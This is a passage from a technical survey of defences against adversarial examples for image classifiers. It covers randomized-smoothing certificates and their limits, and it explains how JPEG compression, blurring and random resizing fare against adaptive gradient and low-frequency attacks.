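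In 2019, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of images, which fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius may make the vote so close that the sampled classifier often abstains.

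Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Apart from a small sampling error, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

The formula puts no limit on $R$, since $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ goes to infinity as $p_A$ approaches 1. But a finite sample can never show that $p_A$ equals 1. If all $n$ copies agree and the permitted error rate is $\alpha$, the best lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a label with a smaller true probability would win all $n$ votes less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The largest possible radius is therefore

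$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues round this to $4\sigma$, which would take about 218,000 copies. More computation helps very little, since 10 million copies raise the limit only to $4.8\sigma$.

An L2 radius of 12 would still fall short of the distance of 16 that Borji's label-keeping attacks reached on CIFAR-10. Certifying it with 100,000 noisy copies requires $\sigma$ above 3.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A black pixel and a white one would differ by less than a third of a standard deviation, and the noise on a CIFAR-10 image would have an L2 length of about 174, more than three times the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. A classifier can still pick up a pattern that spreads over many pixels, but at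 this noise level the radius reaches 12 only if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label.

### Training the base classifier

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy images correctly. Clean photographs don't train a network to do this, so Cohen and colleagues, following Lecuyer, added noise of the same $\sigma$ to the training images. They could then certify 61% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 22% at 1.0. On ImageNet, they certified 49% at 0.5 and 12% at 3.0.

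Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. Their attack runs PGD, or a similar method, against the smoothed classifier, using gradients averaged over the noise. The network then learns the right label for noisy copies of the attacked image. The attack maximises the loss of the average probability, whereas an earlier attack, which Cohen and colleagues found ineffective, maximised the average of the separate losses. To see why this matters, suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. The loss of the average probability is 0.69, while the average loss is 1.20. Nearly all of the 1.20 comes from the copy that is already wrong, so raising that copy's loss further may do little to change the vote.

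Adversarially training the base classifier without accounting for smoothing gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. The new attack is a heuristic, but this doesn't weaken the certificate, which comes entirely from sampling after training.

Training a network for each noise level takes a lot of computation. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead placed a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so that the classifier received a nearly clean image. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to recover an image $x$ from mixtures of the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. To remove noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,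 Carlini and colleagues pick the step at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$, multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and run the model once.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by L2 radius.

| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Adversarially trained with noise (2019) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
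| The same, with pre-training and unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| Custom denoiser and existing classifier (2020) | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoiser and existing classifier (2022) | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, with the classifier fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The diffusion denoiser is far better than the custom one, but on CIFAR-10 it roughly matches adversarial training that also uses extra data. Its advantage is clearer on ImageNet at small radii. It certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, but only 13.1% at 3.0, compared with 23.4%.

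Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is heavy, and may add features of the wrong class. Denoising in many small random steps makes this worse. The resulting images are sharper, but their details often don't belong to the original, and classifiers label them less accurately than the blurry result of a single step. Accuracy also depends on the range of noise used to train the denoiser. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images after a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% after one trained on the full range.

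Their results also show the effect of the sampling limit. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the limit is 0.95, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 45.3% at a radius of 0.75 to exactly zero at 1.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy even without an attacker. As $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1.0, the share of unattacked images that the procedure labelled correctly fell from 88.1% to 77.0% and then 49.5%. A $\sigma$ of 3.1 is more than three times the largest of these values.

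Guaranteeing robustness to every L∞ perturbation within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a certified L2 radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images at a radius of 1.75 using extra data, while the best leaderboard model correctly classifies 75.28% under known attacks. Part of the gap arises because the certified networks are weaker, and part because the certificate must cover the whole L2 ball that contains the smaller box of L∞ perturbations.

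### Certified accuracies from 2025 and 2026

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tightens the confidence intervals used to compute the certified radius. Setting $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$ assumes that all the remaining votes go to one other label. If "cat" has 60% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%, this assumption gives a radius of 0.13 at $\sigma = 0.5$, while the full formula gives 0.38. Bounding every label separately normally requires wider confidence intervals, especially with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The new method typically has to allow for only three to five classes and needs no extra computation.

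*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the diffusion model's errors. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.25 from the previous best of 89.8% to 92.0%. MNIST's handwritten digits are much easier to classify than photographs, and none of the CIFAR-10 results above comes close to this accuracy at that radius. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses heavier noise, with $\sigma$ from 1.0 to 2.0, on 250 ImageNet photographs. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, partly because the extra votes mainly strengthened the winning label on images that were already easy.

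The highest figures in 2026 are for L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, had found that uniform noise works best for this distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, next to its figures for the 2020 method:

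| L1 radius | Uniform noise, 2020 | Laplace-bridged, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% | 85.0% |
| 1.5 | 50.3% | 83.8% |
| 2.0 | 43.7% | 82.7% |
| 2.5 | 31.9% | 81.9% |
| 3.0 | 29.2% | 81.0% |

The comparison leaves out the strongest 2020 results, which used extra data and a different training method to reach 74% at 0.5 and 40% at 3.0. The improvement over those is still very large, but the results in the two columns are justified differently. The 2026 method tracks the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the image, rather than relying on vote counts alone. This approximation can be wrong if the network is highly nonlinear near the image, a case the original certificate covers without any assumption about the network.

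The L1 certificates also give weak L2 guarantees. A perturbation spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image has an L1 norm about 55 times its L2 norm, so a certified L1 radius of 3.0 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.054.

### What the number of pixels rules out

The L2 formula doesn't depend on the number of pixel values, $d$, but the usual conversion to L-infinity divides the radius by $\sqrt{d}$. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 5.3 levels out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.8 levels on an ImageNet photograph. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet requires an L2 radius of 12.2, and so noise with $\sigma$ of about 3.2. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances, but three papers from 2020 showed that no choice of noise helps much for L-infinity on images with many pixels.

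*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. A certificate has to hold for every base classifier, including one that depends only on the sum of all pixel values. Noise changes this sum by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who raises every value by $e$ changes the sum by $de$, which equals one standard deviation when $e$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, that is 2.3 levels on CIFAR-10 and a third of a level on ImageNet. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because the sum of so many independent values is close to Gaussian. When the top label has 99% of the votes and its rival has 1%, the paper's bound limits the certified radius to at most about three times the Gaussian radius.

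*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al., 2020) drops the assumption of independence. If a noise distribution protects every base classifier, shifting it by any permitted perturbation must barely change it. The corners of the L-infinity box are $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from its centre as its faces, and they point in many mutually perpendicular directions, so the noise has to be wide in all of them. For a fixed L-infinity radius, the variance on at least 99% of pixels must therefore grow in proportion to $d$. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies $d$ by 49 and the required standard deviation by about 7. Certifying in L2 and dividing the radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is therefore already close to the best that smoothing can do.

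Yang and colleagues' result also covers noise that changes from image to image. It requires only that images at least a fixed distance apart remain distinguishable after smoothing. Under this condition, a method that uses only the vote shares cannot certify an L-infinity radius that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{d}$, or an L2 radius that grows with $d$.

These theorems describe how the radius scales and contain unspecified constants, so they don't rule out an L2 radius of 12 at any particular image size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a more concrete bound by Wu and colleagues. For Gaussian noise, this bound is roughly $5\sigma$, not far above the limit for 100,000 copies.

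Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a photograph has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, so $\sigma$ could be four times as large for the same accuracy. Kumar and colleagues confirmed part of this by training on CIFAR-10 images at several resolutions. The base classifier became more accurate under the same noise as the resolution rose, and at the lowest noise level this gain was enough to offset the division by $\sqrt{d}$. But people use high-resolution photographs for harder tasks, such as telling apart 1,000 classes. At the same $\sigma$, the typical L2 radius on ImageNet was not substantially larger than on CIFAR-10, so the L-infinity radius shrank almost as fast as the theory predicts.

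A method can avoid these limits by using more information than the vote shares. Dvijotham and colleagues obtained larger radii by computing further statistics of the base classifier, but Yang and colleagues estimated that this takes 100 times as much computation as the ordinary procedure.

### Noise shaped to the data

Gaussian smoothing adds the same amount of noise in every direction, including those in which real images never vary. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects images onto a lower-dimensional space and then smooths there. The projection removes features that carry little information about the data but that an attacker could use.

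Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, fit the noise to each image. They find the image's 500 nearest neighbours in the training data and compute the directions in which these vary, with a variance $\lambda_j$ for each. The noise in direction $j$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. Dividing the coordinate in each direction by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ gives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, so the certificate of Cohen and colleagues applies in the rescaled coordinates. In the original image space, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid that is long in directions where the neighbours vary a lot and short where they vary little.

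On a smile-classification test, the shaped noise kept certified accuracy at 92% with $\sigma = 0.5$, while ordinary noise reduced it to 45%. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the figures were 92% and 93%. The test was small, with 100 faces and 100 noisy copies of each, and Niazi and colleagues didn't retrain the network on noisy images, which puts ordinary smoothing at a heavy disadvantage. At equal $\sigma$, the shaped noise on any pixel is also at most half as large as the ordinary noise, and usually much smaller, because the standard deviation of values between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.5.

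The ellipsoid also excludes almost any pixel-level perturbation an attacker could make, because with 500 neighbours it extends in at most 499 directions and almost any such perturbation has some component outside them. Niazi and colleagues intend the guarantee for natural variation, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray, and they keep the shape of the noise fixed at the original image. A defender who receives only an altered image would have to look up that image's neighbours, and the guarantee would not automatically hold. Niazi and colleagues cite work by Súkeník and colleagues showing that noise that varies with the input can invalidate a certificate unless it varies slowly.

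*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to draw military vehicles in radar images from random viewpoints, instead of adding noise to the images, and takes a majority vote over the views. Under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.005, accuracy was 94.2% with ten views and zero without a defence. Ordinary smoothing reached at most 20.6%, but its accuracy was only 28.9% on unattacked images at $\sigma = 0.01$, which suggests that the base classifier had not learned to handle noise. These figures measure resistance to particular attacks. A vote over generated views has no certified radius unless someone also proves a bound on how much the generator's output can change when its input does.

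### An unchanging answer may be unsuitable

The certificate guarantees only that $g$ gives the same answer at $x$ and at $x + \delta$. The procedure never uses the true label, so it can certify a wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because researchers check the labels afterwards. Even an answer that is right for $x$ may be wrong for the altered image, as with the redrawn digits that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

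This rarely matters on photographs at the radii certified so far, but it would matter a great deal at a radius of 12. A perturbation of length 1.16, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about five levels. By comparison, a low-contrast photograph of a cat, with pixel values that typically differ from mid-grey by 0.2, is at an L2 distance of about 11 from a flat grey square. A certificate of radius 12 would therefore guarantee that $g$ labels the square "cat". An equally faint photograph of a truck could not then have a certified radius of 12 for "truck", because $g$ would have to give the grey square both labels.

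Widening the noise doesn't resolve this. Yang and colleagues point out that a very wide noise distribution makes the smoothed classifier nearly constant and therefore useless for recognition. The option to abstain doesn't by itself protect against label-keeping attacks, because it depends on whether the base classifier's labels for the noisy copies agree, not on whether a person could recognise the picture. If the base classifier consistently labels noisy copies of coloured static "cat", the procedure returns "cat" with a certified radius.

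## JPEG compression, blurring, and random resizing and padding

Input transformations need no training and little computation, but they provide no certificate of robustness. JPEG compression and blurring are meant to remove the perturbation, while random resizing and padding mostly moves it.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice, mainly fine texture. Most attacks pay no attention to an image's balance of coarse and fine detail. According to *Shield* (2018), they therefore tend to add fine detail, which compression can remove. Compressing and decompressing an image goes like this:

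1. Convert each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue.
2. Divide each of the three channels into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block's 64 values as the strengths of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform shade to a fine checkerboard.
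4. Divide each strength by the matching entry of a quantisation table and round the result to a whole number.
5. To reconstruct the image, multiply the whole numbers by the table entries, add up the wave patterns and convert back to red, green and blue.

For a block $X$, the strength of the pattern with frequencies $j$ and $k$ is

$$V_{jk} = N_j N_k \sum_{a=0}^{7}\sum_{b=0}^{7} X_{ab}\,\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(a+\tfrac12\big)j\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(b+\tfrac12\big)k\Big],$$

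where $N_0 = \sqrt{1/8}$ and every other $N_j$ is $1/2$. With this scaling, a change to the block has the same L2 norm whether we measure it in pixel values or in strengths.

Apart from small losses in the colour conversion, only the rounding in step 4 loses information, as Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) point out in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*. The table's entries are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. In the standard brightness table at quality 40, the entry is 20 for the uniform shade and 124 for the finest checkerboard.

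Suppose an attacker brightens a mid-grey block by 8 levels out of 255. The strength of the uniform shade is eight times the block's average, so it rises by 64. Dividing by 20 gives 3.2, which rounds to 3, and the decoded block is 7.5 levels brighter. If the attacker instead adds the finest checkerboard, with a peak of 8 levels, its strength is about 33. Dividing by 124 gives 0.27, which rounds to zero, so the checkerboard disappears.

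### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weight of a pixel $i$ columns and $j$ rows away is

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(i^2+j^2)/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur in pixels. At $\sigma = 1$, the weights along a row are about 0.40 for the pixel itself, 0.24 for each neighbour and 0.05 for the next pixel out. In a smooth area the neighbours have similar values, so averaging changes little. In a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, they nearly cancel.

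A wave that repeats every $P$ pixels keeps its shape, but its height shrinks to a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$ of what it was. At $\sigma = 1$ this gives:

| Wave repeats every | Height left after blurring |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.7% |
| 4 pixels | 29% |
| 8 pixels | 73% |
| 16 pixels | 93% |
| 32 pixels | 98% |

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) blurred 10,000 ImageNet photographs that ten networks had all classified correctly. With a narrow blur, average accuracy stayed close to 100%. Accuracy fell as the blur widened, and eventually the networks classified the fine detail removed by the blur more accurately than the blurred photographs.

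### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, designed this defence for networks that take photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. Each time the network classifies an image, the defence does the following:

1. Draw a whole number $s$ from 299 to 330 and resize the image to $s$ by $s$ pixels.
2. Place it at a random position inside a square of 331 by 331 pixels and fill the border with zeros, which are black.

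An image of size $s$ has $(332-s)^2$ possible positions, from four at size 330 to 1,089 at size 299. The total over all 32 sizes is 12,528 patterns.

### Early tests of JPEG

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that nearly all image collections consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that a perturbation would probably push a photograph away from the images that JPEG can produce, and that compressing it again might bring it back. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, using the one-step attack without accounting for compression, then compressed the results at quality 75. OverFeat's accuracy on clean images was 58%.

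| Budget | Attacked | Attacked, then compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression recovered most of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget but little of it at the largest. To test whether any change of the same size would help, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG had made to each image attacked at 1/255, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so the recovery depends on where JPEG makes its changes, not just their size. They concluded that JPEG was far from a solution, since even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

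Heavier compression can deal with larger perturbations. Aydemir and colleagues compressed attacked ImageNet images by different amounts before passing them to the Inception-v3 network. They measured the compression in decibels, which the table converts into a typical change per pixel value. The last column gives results for a one-step attack repeated in small steps. None of the attacks took the compression into account.

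| Typical change made by JPEG | One step, 5/255 | One step, 10/255 | One step, 20/255 | Many steps, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| 7 levels | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 levels | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 14 levels | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 18 levels | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

For the one-step attack, the best setting moves from 10 to 14 to 18 levels as the budget grows, and the best accuracy drops from 50% to 36%. A defender doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance, so any fixed setting will be too weak for some perturbations and will degrade the image more than necessary for others.

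### Tests of cropping, resizing and padding

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG compression at quality 75 with several other transforms on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50. One of these, similar to random resizing, takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 photograph, enlarges each to full size and averages the model's predictions.

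Guo and colleagues used four attacks: the one-step attack, its many-step version, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a label-changing perturbation with a small L2 norm. They measured each perturbation by dividing its L2 norm by the image's L2 norm, and tested ratios up to about 0.08. In one of their examples, a ratio of 0.075 corresponded to an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

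The attackers knew the network's weights but not that the defender would transform the image. Averaging over crops classified 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, while the network's accuracy on clean images was 76%. Retraining the network on transformed images made every transform more effective against the old attacked images. When the attackers made new images against the retrained networks, still ignoring the transforms, JPEG was a weak defense and cropping worked better. At a ratio of 0.06, a network with cropping had an accuracy of 41.1% to 49.5%, depending on which of the four attacks was used.

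Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transform should be random and have no usable gradient, but neither property guarantees that the transform removes the perturbation.

Xie and colleagues went further and tested attackers who knew about the defence. Their 5,000 ImageNet images were ones that all of their networks classified correctly without it. The first attacker ignored the defence. The second attacked the network with one fixed pattern, the image centred in its border. The third looked for a perturbation that worked on 21 patterns at once, which Xie and colleagues tried on only 500 images because of the computation it took. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3:

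| Attack | No defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker uses 1 pattern | Attacker uses 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| One step, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The figures above 95% are less impressive than they look because DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack both search for small perturbations. The attacked image ends up just across the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can move it back. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) gives the same reason for JPEG's success against DeepFool. The one-step attack uses its whole perturbation budget and succeeds more often.

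The most damaging results are in the last column, where using just 21 of the 12,528 patterns lowered accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack by 34 points and removed the defence's benefit against the one-step attack at 10/255. Averaging gradients over a random sample of patterns at each step serves the same purpose as attacking all the patterns together, which Xie and colleagues considered computationally impossible.

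Shifting the image slightly was enough to disrupt attacks that did not account for the shift. In one test, an image of 330 by 330 pixels was placed in one of the four corners of a slightly larger square. Carlini and Wagner's attack, optimised for three corners, left Inception-v3 with 0.8% accuracy on those three and 70.2% on the fourth. Random changes to brightness, contrast, hue or saturation helped much less than resizing and padding, which suggests that the attack depends on how exactly the perturbation aligns with the network's filters.

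The defence also came second in a public contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Xie and colleagues had combined it with an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. Against 156 attacks, this entry scored 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The contest attacks were general-purpose, so the score is weak evidence of how well the defence withstands an attacker who targets it.

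Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested JPEG compression on ImageNet with a modern ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 60.8% under an attack that ignored the compression and 0.24% under the strongest adaptive attack.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Random resizing and padding barely reduces clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues' four networks kept between 97.3% and 99.3% accuracy on clean images that all four had classified correctly without the defence. Averaging over small crops reduced clean accuracy more, from 76% to 65.4% for Guo and colleagues' network. Räber and colleagues measured 70.3% clean accuracy with JPEG compression.

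These transformations reduce accuracy more on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On images that an undefended network classified perfectly, Borji measured 78% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 40 and 85% after random resizing and padding. Blurring lowered clean accuracy so much that Borji treats the attack results for it as confounded. A one-pixel blur covers 1/32 of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, equivalent to about nine pixels on a photograph 299 pixels wide. Borji's network had also not been trained on blurred images.

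Some of the damage from JPEG comes from artefacts. JPEG compresses each block separately, so heavy compression leaves visible edges between blocks, in the same places in every image. *Shield* trains the network on compressed images to reduce the damage. It also picks each block's quality at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that strong compression reduces accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found a similar pattern in programs that detect AI-generated pictures. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly weakened the attacks on these detectors, but heavier compression lost more accuracy than it recovered.

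### How large a perturbation a transform can erase

The JPEG table gives a rough estimate of the largest perturbation that compression can erase. If a pattern's strength is at the centre of its rounding interval, the strength can change by up to half a table entry without changing the rounded number. For the standard brightness table at quality 40, changing every pattern's strength by half its entry gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.32 per block, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

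A CIFAR-10 image has 16 blocks, which multiplies the norm by 4. A pure brightness change alters red, green and blue equally, which multiplies the norm by another $\sqrt{3}$, so the largest brightness change that JPEG can erase has a norm of about 9.1. If each strength instead moves to a uniformly random point in its interval, the typical norm is 9.1 divided by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 5.3. Both figures assume that every strength starts at the centre of its interval and that no pixel value leaves the range from 0 to 1.

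The limit of 9.1 is more than five times the largest L2 distance that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. It is smaller than the 16 that Borji's attacks reached, but it covers only brightness. The standard table for the colour channels is coarser, so JPEG can erase larger perturbations if they also change colour. JPEG can erase a perturbation near these limits only if the perturbation fits the table, with most of its energy in fine patterns. Ordinary attacks are not designed to produce such perturbations.

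Blurring can erase even more. Suppose an attacker takes a low-contrast CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0.3 and 0.7 and adds stripes one pixel wide that alternately raise and lower the values by 0.3. The resulting values stay between 0 and 1, and the stripes have an L2 norm of 0.3 × 55.4, or about 16.6. By the formula above, a blur with $\sigma = 1$ reduces this norm to 0.12. A program that computes the blur's weights only at whole pixels would leave about 0.24, still less than 2% of the original. Neither figure includes effects at the image's borders.

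Random resizing and padding erases very little. At size 299, it keeps every pixel value and changes only the pixels' positions. At larger sizes, the result depends on the resizing method. Copying the nearest pixel repeats some rows and columns but loses none. Linear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which by calculation would reduce the typical amplitude of one-pixel stripes to about 58% of its original value.

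Erasing a perturbation restores the correct label in a label-changing attack, but it can make it easier to carry out a label-keeping attack, in which the attacker wants the classifier to give the original label. If an attacker covers a photograph with stripes that blurring removes, people see the stripes because they look at the picture before the transform, while the classifier receives almost the original photograph and labels it accordingly. In Borji's tests, label-keeping attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images despite JPEG compression or random resizing.

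However, the stripes alone might not stop people from recognising the picture, because the eye also blurs them from a few steps back.

### Smooth perturbations

All three transforms let smooth perturbations through. JPEG rounds coarse patterns in smaller steps than fine ones. At quality 40, brightening a whole block by a little over 1.25 levels can change the rounded value, whereas the finest checkerboard pattern needs a typical pixel change of nearly 8 levels. Blurring with $\sigma = 1$ keeps 93% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 16 pixels.

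Shifting the image also has less effect on smooth perturbations. If a wave with a period of $P$ pixels shifts by one pixel, the difference between its old and new versions has $2\sin(\pi/P)$ times the wave's amplitude. This factor is 2 for one-pixel stripes, because light and dark swap, and about 0.2 for a wave that repeats every 32 pixels. Longer shifts make a bigger difference, but a smooth perturbation moves together with the objects in the photograph, and networks learn to recognise objects in different positions.

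Removing coarse patterns too would discard much of what identifies an object. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested whether an attack can succeed by changing only these patterns. They applied the cosine transform to whole ImageNet photographs and restricted Carlini and Wagner's attack to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, leaving 2,352 numbers to adjust instead of 150,528.

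The attack still succeeded on every image against an undefended ResNet-50. Its average squared error corresponds to an L2 norm of about 3.2, compared with 2.0 for the unrestricted attack. The permitted waves all repeat over at least 16 pixels, so a blur with $\sigma = 1$ would leave at least 86% of each wave's amplitude, even for waves that vary in both directions. When the attack could adjust only 147 numbers, its success rate dropped to 56%. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) likewise notes that restricting a perturbation to low frequencies protects it from JPEG but sometimes weakens it.

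Guo, Frank and Weinberger attacked networks protected by JPEG compression at quality 75 or by reducing each pixel value to 3 bits. They used the boundary attack, which relies only on the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original photograph, keeping a step only if the label remains wrong.

The attack made no progress against either transform in 30,000 queries when its steps used ordinary pixel noise. With low-frequency noise, it reached an average squared error of about 0.001, which is an L2 norm of 12.3 or a typical change of 8 levels per pixel value. The attacker didn't need to know which transform the defender was using. The same paper reports that a low-frequency attack by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker got past all the top defences from the 2017 contest, including random resizing and padding.

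Smooth perturbations can also be large without looking suspicious. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, used a network that adds colour to grey photographs. They adjusted the network's colour hints to find natural-looking colours that made a ResNet-50 give a wrong label of their choice. Colours usually vary little within an object, so the perturbations were locally smooth.

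After JPEG compression at quality 75, 38–52% of these recoloured images still fooled the network, compared with 12–13% for two standard attacks. After smoothing over 3×3-pixel squares, the figures were 38–51% for the recoloured images and 15–22% for the standard attacks. With 2×2-pixel squares, the recoloured images fooled the network no more often than the stronger standard attack did.

The colour changes were also much larger than the standard perturbations, so smoothness probably isn't the whole explanation. Bhattad and colleagues tested a second attack that copies texture from another photograph. Its perturbations were large but fine-grained, and 31–36% of its images still fooled the network after JPEG compression.

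## Attacking transforms with straight-through and averaged gradients

In most early tests of JPEG compression, attackers computed their gradients without accounting for the compression. Including it is difficult because JPEG rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. Random resizing and padding has a gradient, but it changes with every random draw. Attackers have standard methods for handling both problems.

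### Why rounding stops a gradient attack

A rounding function is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero there and undefined at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive operations, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.52, a defence rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and the attacker wants to raise a score $s$ that equals 4 times the rounded value. The pixel rounds to 0.5, so the score is 2.0. Its gradient is

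$$\frac{ds}{dx} = 4 \times \frac{d\,\mathrm{round}(x)}{dx} = 4 \times 0 = 0.$$

PGD moves each pixel value by the sign of its slope, so a pixel with zero slope doesn't move. The model is still easy to fool, because any value just above 0.55 rounds to 0.6 and raises the score to 2.4.

The straight-through gradient replaces rounding's zero derivative with 1, as if rounding returned its input unchanged, so the gradient is 4. A step of 0.05 in that direction takes the pixel to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6. A step of 0.02 would leave the rounded value at 0.5, but the attacker keeps the unrounded 0.54, and a second step of the same size takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

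### The straight-through estimator and its general form

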